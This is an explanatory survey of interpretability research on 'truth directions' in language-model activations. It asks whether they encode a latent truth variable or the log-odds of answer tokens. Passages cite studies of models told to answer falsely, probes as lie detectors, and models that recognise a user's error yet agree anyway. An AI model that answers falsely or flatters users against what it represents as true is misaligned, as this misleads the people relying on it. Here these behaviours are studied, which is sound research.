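# Truth directions in language models: a latent truth variable or the log-odds of "True" and "Yes"?

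## What truth directions are and what the dispute is about

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which true and false statements separate. To find one, researchers run the model on sentences they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They save the vector of activations at a chosen point in the model for each sentence and fit a linear classifier, or linear probe, to those vectors. On simple facts, the probe often reaches almost perfect accuracy, even on topics absent from its training data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes only on number comparisons, in LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the probes classified claims about the meaning of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. But in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions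 in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for simple city facts does much worse on statements that require counting over a list of cities.

Few researchers now doubt that the separation exists, but they disagree about what it represents. A language model predicts text, including words like "True" and "Yes", so a model about to give a verdict must compute a number that favours one answer over its opposite. The truth direction might encode only that number. This matters to anyone who hopes to use a probe as a lie detector, because a probe that only reproduces the model's answer adds little to asking the model.

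### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector that in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, takes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward block does further computation at the current position, and both add their results to the vector already there:

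state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

After the last layer the model rescales the state (normalization) and compares it with every token in the vocabulary. Each token w has an unembedding vector u_w, and the dot product of u_w with the normalized state h is the token's logit, z_w. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out, the softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

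P(w) = exp(z_w) / (sum of exp(z_v) over all tokens v)

The model does this at every position. Even after the full stop of an ordinary encyclopedia sentence, it assigns some probability to both "True" and "False", though both may be tiny. The stream also has plenty of room for information that doesn't directly affect the probability of any output token. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with large states, the embeddings and unembeddings occupy a fairly small share of the dimensions.

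### How a probe finds a direction

Researchers usually take the state from the last token of the statement, often the full stop. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no earlier position has access to the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark also chose this position because of an experiment in LLaMA-2-13B, in which they copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. Copying an activation at the statement's final word or its punctuation pushed the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

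Two common methods find a truth direction from states x labeled 1 (true) or 0 (false). Poulis and colleagues use logistic regression. They subtract the average state, then search for a vector w, the truth direction, that brings the logistic function of w · x as close as possible to the labels. The mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark needs no search, because its direction is the average state of the true statements minus the average state of the false ones.

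Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose another feature, such as the topic of the sentence, varies independently of truth but points partly the same way in activation space. Logistic regression adjusts its vector to avoid the interference, while the difference of means does not. Two probes with the same accuracy may therefore point in different directions, which is a problem for any claim that "the" truth direction equals some other vector. Another method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works without labels. It fits a probe whose outputs for two contradictory versions of a text are opposite and confident.

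Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 2.0 and 0.5 and two false ones score 1.0 and −1.0, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, so flipping its sign would make it nearly perfect.

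### The identity at the output layer

Take the probabilities of "True" and "False" at a position where the model is about to answer, and divide one by the other. Both have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels, and the logarithm removes the exponentials:

log [P(True) / P(False)] = z_True − z_False = (u_True − u_False) · h

The left side is the answer log-odds. The right side is a linear probe whose direction needs no separate training. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) builds its analysis on the fact that the sign of the log-odds determines a model's answer when it may answer only YES or NO.

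The identity is exact, apart from a constant if the output layer has bias terms, but its h is the state after normalization. In many models, normalization divides the state by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) shows how to fold the gain into the unembedding vectors, after which the direction of the raw state affects which answer is more probable, but its length does not. The identity also applies to only one pair of tokens. If we sum the probabilities of "True", "true" and "Yes" and divide by the sum for their opposites, the log of that ratio is no longer exactly linear in h.

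A small example with invented numbers shows how much this settles and how much it leaves open. Let states have four coordinates and let the vocabulary hold three tokens:

- u_True = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- u_False = (−1, 1, 0, 0)
- u_the = (0, 0, 1, 0)

The model reads a true statement and a request for a verdict, and its last raw state is (3, 3, −3, 3). The root mean square is 3, so h = (1, 1, −1, 1) if the gains are all 1. The logits are 2, 0 and −1, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The log-odds of "True" over "False" are the log of 0.84/0.11, which is about 2. The shortcut gives the same result, since u_True − u_False = (2, 0, 0, 0) and its dot product with h is 2. If h is (−1, 1, −1, −1) for a false statement, the log-odds are −2.

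The fourth coordinate also tracks truth, at +1 for the true statement and −1 for the false one, though every unembedding vector is zero in that coordinate. A mass-mean probe fitted to these two states has the direction (2, 0, 0, 2), so it mixes the first coordinate, which sets the answer, with the fourth, which doesn't affect it. Suppose the model is then told to lie about the true statement, and its state becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1). The log-odds are −2, so the model answers "False". The fourth coordinate is still +1, and the probe's score is 0.

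On honest data, the first coordinate, the fourth and the blend all separate true statements from false ones perfectly, so you can't tell from accuracy on that data which of them a probe has found. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. When the true answer and the answer the task prescribes are the same on every training example, a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe are the same probe.

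### Three views

On the log-odds view, a truth direction represents how strongly the model favours affirmation tokens ("True", "Yes", "correct") over their opposites, either at the output or as that preference forms in earlier layers. This view is attractive because it doesn't require a separate truth variable. The identity guarantees that a model able to answer true-or-false questions has such a direction at its last layer, so finding one there with a probe is not surprising by itself.

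The latent-variable view holds that a model estimates whether text is true because the estimate helps it predict many kinds of later text, and "True" is only one of the tokens affected. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give the example of a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax. A model that represents this claim as false can raise the probability that the same writer goes on to call the Earth flat. They trained small transformers on sequences of subjects and attributes with no word for "true" in the data, and a linear truth direction still formed. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that the directions in large pretrained models have this origin.

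The third possibility is that the direction tracks something that correlates with truth in the test sentences, rather than truth itself or the answer. For example, "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so a measure of familiarity would separate true from false in simple statements about cities well. Other correlates are harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark concede that their uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Because this view covers many possible correlates, testing it requires naming each one and using statements where it and truth differ.

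### Three strengths of the log-odds claim

Arguments about the log-odds view often go astray because "the direction is just the log-odds" can mean quite different things.

The literal claim is that the probe's direction equals u_True − u_False. At the last layer, researchers can check this by computing the cosine between the two directions. At earlier layers they can try the logit lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as applying the final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate state as if it were the last, but the result isn't guaranteed to mean much there. A wider theory, as in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), extends the identity from pairs of answer words to concepts in general. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theory's guarantees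 cover only the last layer.

The literal claim that the truth direction is the difference between the answer tokens' unembeddings fits the geometry poorly, even on a task that should favor it. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They compared the difference between the YES and NO unembeddings with the difference between the mean states of valid and invalid cases. The cosine was 0.19 for the smallest model and rose to 0.26 with scale, while identical directions would give 1. Yet the unembedding difference separated valid from invalid cases 75% as well as the best probe direction in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and as well as the best probe direction in the 4-billion-parameter model. Directions with a low cosine can sort the same cases equally well, so a low cosine alone does not refute the log-odds view.

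A looser version, the upstream claim, is that the direction is whatever later layers turn into the unembedding difference. The copying experiment in LLaMA-2-13B fits this claim. Activations at the end of the statement influenced the verdict, but only later states, at the position where the model predicts its answer, decoded directly into words like "true". However, the claim is very hard to refute, because any representation of truth that the model uses in answering satisfies it, including a latent truth variable. The upstream claim is distinctive only with the added condition that the direction feeds into affirmation tokens and their opposites and into little else.

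Another claim is that the direction appears only on demand, when the prompt asks for a verdict. This is false for at least one model. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct bare statements with no question, and probes for city facts were nearly perfect from the fourth of its 32 layers. When they put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the new directions for simple facts were in places almost orthogonal to the old ones. Without the closing "Answer:" cue, the direction was again close to the bare-statement one. These results still allow a weaker on-demand claim, that the model has one direction for reading a statement and another for preparing a verdict, and that the log-odds view describes only the second. However, the comparison is confounded because the cue also moves the probe to a later token, and even a nonsense prefix with "Answer:" at the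 end shifted the direction somewhat.

### Where the predictions differ

| Test | Log-odds view | Latent-variable view | Correlate view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with no answer slot | Literal claim: no reason for the direction to matter. Upstream claim: present if the model prepares verdicts in advance. On-demand claim: absent, or different. | Present, because the truth of a passage bears on what follows it | Present wherever the correlate is |
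| Negation ("Paris is not in France") | Follows the verdict the model would give, so it holds if the model handles "not" | Holds, because a false denial is still a falsehood | Flips if the correlate is word association; may hold for other correlates |
| A model that answers falsely | Goes with the false answer; AUROC against the truth falls below 0.5 | Keeps tracking the truth while the answer changes | Depends on whether the correlate changes with the instruction to lie |
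| Tokens other than "True" and "Yes" | Shifting the state along the direction changes affirmation tokens and their opposites, and little else | The shift also changes later claims, and how confidently the model predicts them | Changes whatever the correlate affects, possibly nothing |

Negation mainly tests the correlate view. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of affirmative city statements and the log-probability that the model assigned to them. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe for plausible text should therefore invert on negations. Poulis and colleagues found this inversion in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. Researchers describe this pattern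 with a general truth direction, t_G, and a polarity-sensitive one, t_P. The inversion disappeared in the middle layers. However, the log-odds and latent-variable views both predict success on negation, so such success can't decide between them.

False answers separate those two if the probe's training data has not already confounded them. Jayabahu works through the arithmetic for a yes-or-no task in which the model should answer one party truthfully and another falsely. If a probe fitted on the truthful cases has an AUROC of a against the truth in the false-answer cases, its AUROC against the prescribed answer must be 1 − a, because the labels are opposites. An AUROC near 0 against the truth is therefore consistent with a probe that follows the answer. It is not evidence that the model no longer represents the truth, which may be readable along another direction, like the fourth coordinate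 in the invented example.

The last row of the table bears most directly on the dispute and is the hardest to test. Testing it requires intervening on the model's state and then measuring the effect on tokens that wouldn't answer a true-or-false question.

### True statements and correct answers

Papers on "truthfulness" probe two things. Some use statements that the model reads, labeled true or false, and others use answers that the model generates, labeled correct or incorrect. Poulis and colleagues make the same distinction, between input-truth and output-truth. Marks and Tegmark study only statements, and by their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value.

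Even in a yes-or-no task, whether a statement is true and whether the model's answer is correct are different labels. A model that reads "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and answers "No" has read a false statement and given a correct answer. Suppose a model makes errors equally often, and with the same spread of confidence, on true and false statements. Its answer log-odds may rank statements by truth very well, but they will rank its answers by correctness at an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because high values occur with both right and wrong "Yes" answers, and low values occur in the same way with right and wrong "No" answers. Only the magnitude of the log-odds, which measures confidence, could carry information about correctness.

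The identity is even less useful for open questions. The competing answers might be "Paris" and "Rome" for one question and "1912" and "1915" for the next, so no fixed pair of unembedding vectors defines a single log-odds direction for a probe to match. Correlates of correctness are also a greater problem here. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions and labelled them with a keyword rule, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness on unseen problems slightly better than probes on the hidden states (AUROC 0.870 against 0.856).

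## The log-odds view: a truth direction is a preference for "True" over "False"

On true-or-false questions, a competent model's answer log-odds already separate true statements from false ones. This supports the log-odds view, because a probe's success at the last layer then needs no further explanation.

A general theory of how language models represent concepts supports this argument. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept by pairs of output words. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), explains why training would give such concepts a direction. Neither paper tests the theory on truth. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, comes closest to applying it to truth, by describing a direction for factual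 error as an axis between rejection and endorsement. But Pandey doesn't reduce the direction to a choice of words, and argues that models register a user's error even when they agree with it.

### Concepts as pairs of words

For Park and colleagues, a concept is something that can vary in the output while everything else stays the same. The pairs "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen" both express the concept male⇒female. The concept has a direction g at the output if the differences between the paired unembedding vectors are all positive multiples of g. For any final state h it then follows that

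log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (u_queen − u_king) · h = α (g · h)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The first equality is the identity that also holds for "True" and "False". The second adds that one direction sets the log-odds for every pair that expresses the concept.

For truth, the pairs would be "False"/"True", "No"/"Yes" and "incorrect"/"correct". If their differences are parallel, one direction gives the model's answer in whichever words the prompt asks for, which would make the log-odds view much stronger. But whether they are parallel has to be tested, and truth is not among the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues examined in LLaMA-2-7B. Most of those are grammatical, such as singular and plural, and others relate languages to each other or countries to their capitals. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired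 words lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticizes the method for covering only binary concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, a limit that does not affect "True" and "False". It also objects that word pairs can leave it unclear which concept they isolate. This objection is more serious here, because "Yes" and "No" can express a judgment of fact, but also agreement with a person, permission, or acceptance of an offer.

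The concept that these pairs define also differs from truth itself. A model asked "Is it false that Paris is in France?" should answer "No", although the statement about Paris is true. A direction built from "No" and "Yes" tracks the answer rather than the truth of the statement. Park and colleagues also assume that each output word reveals the concept's value, as "king" reveals male, but most words in ordinary text, such as "the" or "river", have no place on a scale from "False" to "True". The theory therefore gives us a direction for verdicts, which is what the log-odds view needs, but it doesn't cover text that contains no verdict.

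### Why a low cosine is weak evidence

Park and colleagues also define a concept's direction among states. They take pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that change the probability of female words relative to male ones without affecting unrelated concepts. If the differences between the paired states all point the same way, that shared direction is a second direction, e, for the same concept. A mass-mean probe at the answer position estimates something like e, because it is also a difference between states.

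The two directions can differ. Park and colleagues prove that e · g is positive when both belong to the same concept, and zero when they belong to concepts that can vary independently. Beyond that, the output probabilities don't determine the angle between them. In an invented example, u_True − u_False and the difference between the mean states are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every state by 10 changes the two differences to (10, 1) and (0.1, 1). All dot products, and so all output probabilities, stay the same, but the cosine drops to about 0.2.

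The low cosines that Villuri and colleagues measured in Qwen3 are therefore compatible even with a fairly literal log-odds claim.

The proper comparison corrects for the spread of the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues do this by multiplying g by the inverse covariance matrix of all unembedding vectors, which gives an estimate of e. The log-odds view predicts that a mass-mean direction will resemble this corrected version of u_True − u_False, not the raw difference. The match may still be imperfect, because a trained probe also picks up anything that correlates with the labels. For example, if the true statements in a dataset are more often about famous cities, the probe can also learn to detect fame, whereas u_True − u_False does not depend on the dataset.

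The correction depends on an assumption about how concepts vary across the vocabulary. That assumption still allows many inner products, and Park and colleagues pick a convenient one. They support their choice by showing that it makes most pairs of unrelated concepts nearly orthogonal, but the post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. The objection weakens the evidence for this correction but doesn't affect the algebra that links word differences to log-odds.

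Interventions provide better evidence for the correction. Park and colleagues added the corrected male⇒female direction to the final state for "Long live the", where LLaMA-2's most probable next word was "king". As they increased the strength, "queen" became the most probable and "king" fell out of the top five. In a related test, the same direction raised "queen" relative to "king" but did not change "King" relative to "king". An equivalent truth direction would raise or lower "True" relative to "False" without affecting capitalization or language. When Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to activations, they scored the result by the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). The log-odds view predicts success on that score, but the score doesn't measure effects on other words.

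### How training could produce the direction

Park and colleagues describe what a concept direction is, but not why a model would have one. Jiang and colleagues try to derive these directions from next-token prediction, starting with a simplified model of text.

In their model, a set of hidden yes-or-no variables, called concepts, determines each next token. The context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word concerns royalty but leaves gender open, so it may be "king" or "queen". The probability of each depends only on the settled concepts. The language model must learn these probabilities using a vector f(d) for each context d and a vector g(c) for each token, represented by its combination of concepts c. As in a real model, the probabilities are the softmax of the dot products of f(d) with each g(c).

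Suppose two tokens differ only in one concept, and v is the difference between their unembedding vectors. In a context that leaves the concept open, f(d) · v is the log-odds of one token over the other. Jiang and colleagues assume that the model's learned log-odds depend only on the concept's overall frequency, not on the context or on the tokens' other properties. They call this matching log-odds.

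Let v₁ be the vector for "king"/"queen" and v₂ the vector for "man"/"woman". If both pairs have the same log-odds in every context d that leaves gender open, then f(d) · (v₁ − v₂) = 0 for all those contexts. So v₁ and v₂ have the same projection onto the space that the vectors f(d) span, and gender has a single direction there.

The assumption holds if the concepts are independent of one another, but truth probably isn't independent of the others. Careful prose and confident claims about familiar subjects are true more often than rumors are, so the odds of "True" over "False" should vary with the context. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the log-odds to match in every context is stringent. The result also concerns contexts that leave the concept open, whereas researchers find truth directions using statements that the model can usually judge true or false.

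### The part played by gradient descent

Once a context settles a concept, one of the two tokens should have a probability near zero, so the log-odds should be very large. For these cases, Jiang and colleagues rely on gradient descent, which trains the model by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce a loss.

Applied to truth, their simplified problem has two states: a, after a true statement and a request for a verdict, and b, after a false one. With v = u_True − u_False, the loss is

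exp(−a · v) + exp(b · v)

The first term falls as the model favors "True" more strongly after the true statement, and the second falls as it favors "False" more strongly after the false one. No finite v brings the loss to zero, so gradient descent keeps making v longer, and its direction converges to the one that separates a from b by the widest margin. The difference vector for "Yes" and "No" is trained on the same two states, so it converges to the same direction, even if the log-odds never match as assumed earlier.

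If gradient descent also adjusts the states, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, then a − b also turns towards v, and their cosine approaches 1. This is a much stronger prediction than the positive dot product of Park and colleagues, but the problem it comes from is much smaller than the one a real model faces. A real model has to assign probabilities to thousands of tokens in contexts that settle many concepts at once, and any of these can pull the vectors in other directions.

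Jiang and colleagues first checked the theory on simulated data with three to seven concepts. The average cosine between state differences and token differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.99. Then, for LLaMA-2-7B, they sampled 150 sentences, each in two languages, from translated books for each of four language pairs. They averaged the difference between the states for the two versions and compared it with word differences for Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. The change from French to Spanish sentences aligned better with matching word concepts than with unrelated ones. Matching concepts also aligned better in a further test on pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two.

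The cosines in LLaMA-2 were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of natural language and to abstract concepts that may need more than one dimension. Their results support the idea that training partly aligns state directions with word directions. Language is a favorable case, however, because the language of a passage affects nearly every later word. Whether a statement is true affects the words that follow it less directly, unless someone asks if it is true.

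### The theory also fits a latent truth variable

Jiang and colleagues start with latent concepts and argue that log-odds directions appear because those concepts affect which token comes next. By the same reasoning, if a model infers whether text is true, and that inference affects the probabilities of "True" and "False", we should expect a direction for the log-odds of those answers. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence against a latent truth variable.

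The two accounts disagree about whether the direction affects much besides verdicts. Jiang and colleagues' model is a poor guide here because each token in it reveals the value of every concept, so the word "the" would have to reveal whether the preceding text was true.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, remove that requirement. In their model, several combinations of concepts can produce the same text, and a concept may leave no visible mark on it. Under some further conditions they show that the final state is approximately

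h ≈ A · log P(concepts | text) + b

where the logarithm stands for a list with one entry for each combination of concepts, and A and b are the same for all texts. The state thus contains, in linear form, the model's estimate of what produced the text. The matrix A depends on how much different next tokens reveal about the concepts. If truth were independent of the other concepts and of the next token, it would drop out of the state altogether.

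This result does not require the evidence about truth to come from "True" or "Yes". If only affirmation tokens and their opposites carried such evidence, truth would change the state only by shifting their log-odds, as in the log-odds view. If other tokens carried it too, there would be a reason for the state to represent truth even when no verdict is expected, as in the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues. However, the approximation is good only if the context and the next word together nearly determine the values of the concepts, which is plausible for familiar facts but much less so for obscure ones.

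### Reaching the middle layers

This mathematics applies to the last layer, but researchers often find truth directions much earlier. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate activations. Jiang and colleagues give each context a freely adjustable vector, so their model has no layers. To cover probes in the middle of the network, the log-odds view needs an account of how an earlier direction becomes a preference for a word.

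A middle-layer state can affect the final log-odds of "True" over "False" in two ways. The residual stream can carry a component along u_True − u_False unchanged to the last layer, and later layers can read a component that has no direct effect on the answer and write one that does. Suppose a middle-layer state is (a, b), u_True − u_False is (2, 0), and a later layer adds 3b to the first coordinate. Ignoring normalization, the final log-odds are 2a + 6b. The middle-layer direction that determines the log-odds is therefore (2, 6), whose cosine with (2, 0) is only about 0.32.

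The logit lens, which applies the output layer to an earlier state, measures only the direct route. For the state (0, 1) it gives log-odds of 0, although the model ends up with log-odds of 6 in favor of "True". The lens can also give larger values than the output does. Pandey used it on prompts in which a user proposes a wrong answer, and compared cases where the model corrected the user with cases where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, the gap in log-odds between the two reached 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 at the output. Either later layers undid part of the difference or the lens exaggerated it, since its values at different layers may not be on the same scale. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the output, where it was only 1.9.

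Real conversions are also less simple than adding 3b. Later layers are nonlinear and their effect depends on the rest of the prompt, so one middle-layer direction may favor "True" in one prompt and have little effect in another. The residual stream also runs along a single token position, so a component at a statement's full stop can affect an answer several tokens later only if attention carries it there. Its direct effect at the full stop is on the log-odds of "True" as the next word, which is rarely a likely continuation in ordinary text.

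These difficulties don't refute the log-odds view for middle layers, but they remove the guarantee it has at the last layer. For a middle layer, researchers have to show that later layers convert the direction a probe finds into an answer of "True" or "False".

### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

Pandey looked for a link between a direction and the answer by taking the direction's dot product with every unembedding vector and listing the words that scored highest and lowest. The positive end of this direction marks incorrect claims. In Gemma, the highest-scoring words included "neither", "none", "nothing" and "meaningless", and the lowest-scoring included "yup", "yep", "agreed" and "yes". In Qwen, the words were mostly Chinese but the pattern was similar, with "never" and an expression for "don't recognize" at one end and "indeed" and "Verified" at the other.

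This is roughly what we would expect on the log-odds view. The words for agreement fit it very well. Those at the opposite end fit less well, since "nothing" and "meaningless" are not ordinary answers to a true-or-false question. Pandey lists neither "true" nor "false", though these were the answers requested in the prompts for factual claims. So the direction looks more like a broad contrast between acceptance and rejection than the difference between one pair of answer tokens.

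However, Pandey took the directions from the last token of prompts such as "Am I correct?" and "Is the following true or false". The model is about to answer at that position, so every view predicts that its state will favor some affirmation tokens over others. Applying the same method to bare statements would tell us more. Pandey also reports only the words, without their scores, the layer, or the word lists for other directions. Even a random direction has a highest-scoring word, so we need the scores and a comparison with other directions to judge how strong the pattern is.

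A vocabulary list is also biased towards the log-odds view. Suppose a direction carries a latent truth variable that raises the probability of accurate claims later in the text. It should favor "round" after "The Earth is" and the right year after a question about a date. Because these words change with the context, we wouldn't expect them in a fixed list, but "Yes" and "agreed" can appear there because they express acceptance in almost any context. The list could therefore look the same whether the direction affects only verdicts or much else too.

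Pandey's comparison with matters of opinion is more informative. If the direction for factual error were just a general preference for "No" over "Yes", it should also appear when a model agrees or disagrees with a claim such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". But the direction for opinions was nearly orthogonal to the factual one, with absolute cosines below 0.14 in every model tested. This is evidence against the broadest version of the log-odds view, in which one direction for "Yes" serves every kind of question. The evidence is not decisive, because Qwen3-8B agreed with all the opinions in a related test. Its answers may therefore have barely differed between the prompts Pandey used to compute the opinion direction.

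## The latent-variable view: models infer truth because it predicts later text

Most of the text that a language model trains on doesn't label statements as true or false, so choosing between "True" and "False" is a tiny part of what it learns to do. Ravfogel and colleagues give the most detailed argument that truth directions come from predicting ordinary text instead. Their moon-landing hoaxer example relies on the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, their term for the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones.

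### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real text using the corpus from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels whether each event mentioned in a document actually happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions labeled certainly true or certainly false, of which 2.09% were false. If false mentions fell at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than chance would produce.

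However, these labels record whether the text says an event happened, not whether the text is true. The annotators had to judge events "based solely on the provided text", so a certainly false event is one that the text itself denies. "The army did not attack the city" contains such an event and may be true. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *MAVEN* that they come from Wikipedia, where we would expect few false claims. The check therefore shows that denials cluster, which is much less surprising, since an article about a cancelled expedition will mention several things that never took place.

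The clustering is also weak. The figures imply that if one event in an article is false, a second one is false about 4% of the time, compared with 2% overall. The hypothesis remains plausible, since some sources are more reliable than others, but testing it requires a corpus whose claims are labeled true or false.

### The value of one hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which the hypothesis holds by construction. Every sequence has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, another subject x′ and another attribute y′. Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). Before each sequence, the generator draws a hidden bit T. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise T is 0 and the generator picks both attributes at random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo".

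T never appears in the sequence, but a model that has memorized the facts can infer it from the first pair. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. To see how much inferring T lowers this loss on the last attribute, we can compare a model that ignores T with one that uses it, assuming that the number of attributes, |A|, is large.

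- In a true sequence, the model that ignores T gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ, so its loss is −log ρ. The model that knows T gives it a probability of 1, so its loss is 0.
- In a false sequence, the model that ignores T has only 1 − ρ to spread over all the attributes, so its loss is −log((1 − ρ)/|A|). The model that knows T spreads its whole probability evenly, so its loss is log |A|.

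Ignoring T therefore costs an extra −log ρ in true sequences and an extra −log(1 − ρ) in false ones. Weighting these by how often each kind of sequence occurs gives the average saving from knowing T:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This saving is the binary entropy of ρ. With natural logarithms, the saving for ρ = 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats per sequence, or 0.72 bits. For ρ = 0.99 it is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056 nats, or 0.08 bits. The saving is largest, at one bit, when true and false sequences are equally common.

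At ρ = 0.99, the 1% of sequences that are false account for 0.046 of the 0.056 nats. When falsehoods are rare, tracking truth helps mainly by keeping the model from being very confident in a correct fact just after a false statement.

### How matching facts cancel

The entropy calculation gives a model a reason to infer T, but it doesn't explain how a network would do so, or why the result would be a direction. For this, Ravfogel and colleagues analyze a network with a single layer, in which each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. Each token z has one coordinate for its embedding, e_z, and a separate one for its unembedding vector, u_z. Each position t also has a coordinate of its own, p_t. The only part that learns is a matrix W, which transforms the tokens before the attention block averages them. After training, W has roughly this effect on a subject x and an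 attribute y:

- W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)
- W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

All four coefficients are positive, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs. For "France", the matrix adds the stored attribute "Paris" to the output and subtracts "France"; for "Paris", it adds "France" and subtracts "Paris". When the attention block combines the two outputs, the France terms have opposite signs, as do the Paris terms, so they cancel at least partly, and completely if the coefficients are equal. After "France Tokyo", nothing cancels, so the sum contains France, Japan, Paris and Tokyo terms, and its squared length is 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ larger than after "France Paris".

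Layer normalization then turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. Suppose all four coefficients are 3, the next subject is "Germany", and W adds nothing for the positions. Before normalization, the state at "Germany" is

- after "France Paris": p₃ + u_Berlin, with length √2
- after "France Tokyo": p₃ + u_Berlin − e_France + e_Japan + u_Paris − u_Tokyo, with length √6

Dividing by the length gives "Berlin" a score of 0.71 after the true pair and 0.41 after the false one. With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, the state has 83 coordinates, so root-mean-square normalization multiplies these scores by √83, or about 9.1. Softmax then gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.94 after the true pair and 0.35 after the false one, where "Paris" also gets 0.35. The best possible prediction after a false pair would spread the probability evenly over all attributes. The network doesn't reach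 this, but it is much less confident than after a true pair, which reduces its loss.

The first theorem of Ravfogel and colleagues states this in general. Let the gap be the normalized score of the correct attribute g(x′) minus that of its strongest rival, before multiplication by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For any W of the form above:

- after a true pair, gap ≥ min(β₁, β₂) / (3√C) > 0
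- after a false pair, gap = 0

C is a positive number that depends on the coefficients. The gap is zero after a false pair because the two subjects' attributes tie, as "Berlin" and "Paris" do in the example.

The second theorem concerns the truth direction at the first attribute. Without normalization, no direction can separate true pairs from false ones, whatever the coefficients. For example, swapping the attributes of the true pairs "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" gives the false pairs "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". Before normalization, each state is a sum of separate contributions from its subject, its attribute and its positions, so the two true states add up to the same vector as the two false ones. A linear probe must then give both groups the same total score, so it can't put one group above a threshold and the other below it.

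With normalization a separating direction exists whenever 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ ≠ 0, and one such direction is simply p₂, the coordinate for the second position. Its value is 1 in every state before normalization and 1/length afterwards. With coefficients of 3, that is 0.71 for "France Paris" and 0.30 for "France Tokyo". If α₁ = α₂ = α, β₁ = β₂ = β and the contributions of the positions cancel, the published margin between each class and the boundary is at least

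δ = (1 / 2√2) · (1 − 1/√(1 + α² + β²))

This formula omits a factor of ½ that comes from averaging over two tokens. Restoring it changes α² + β² to (α² + β²)/4, so the margin is smaller but still positive.

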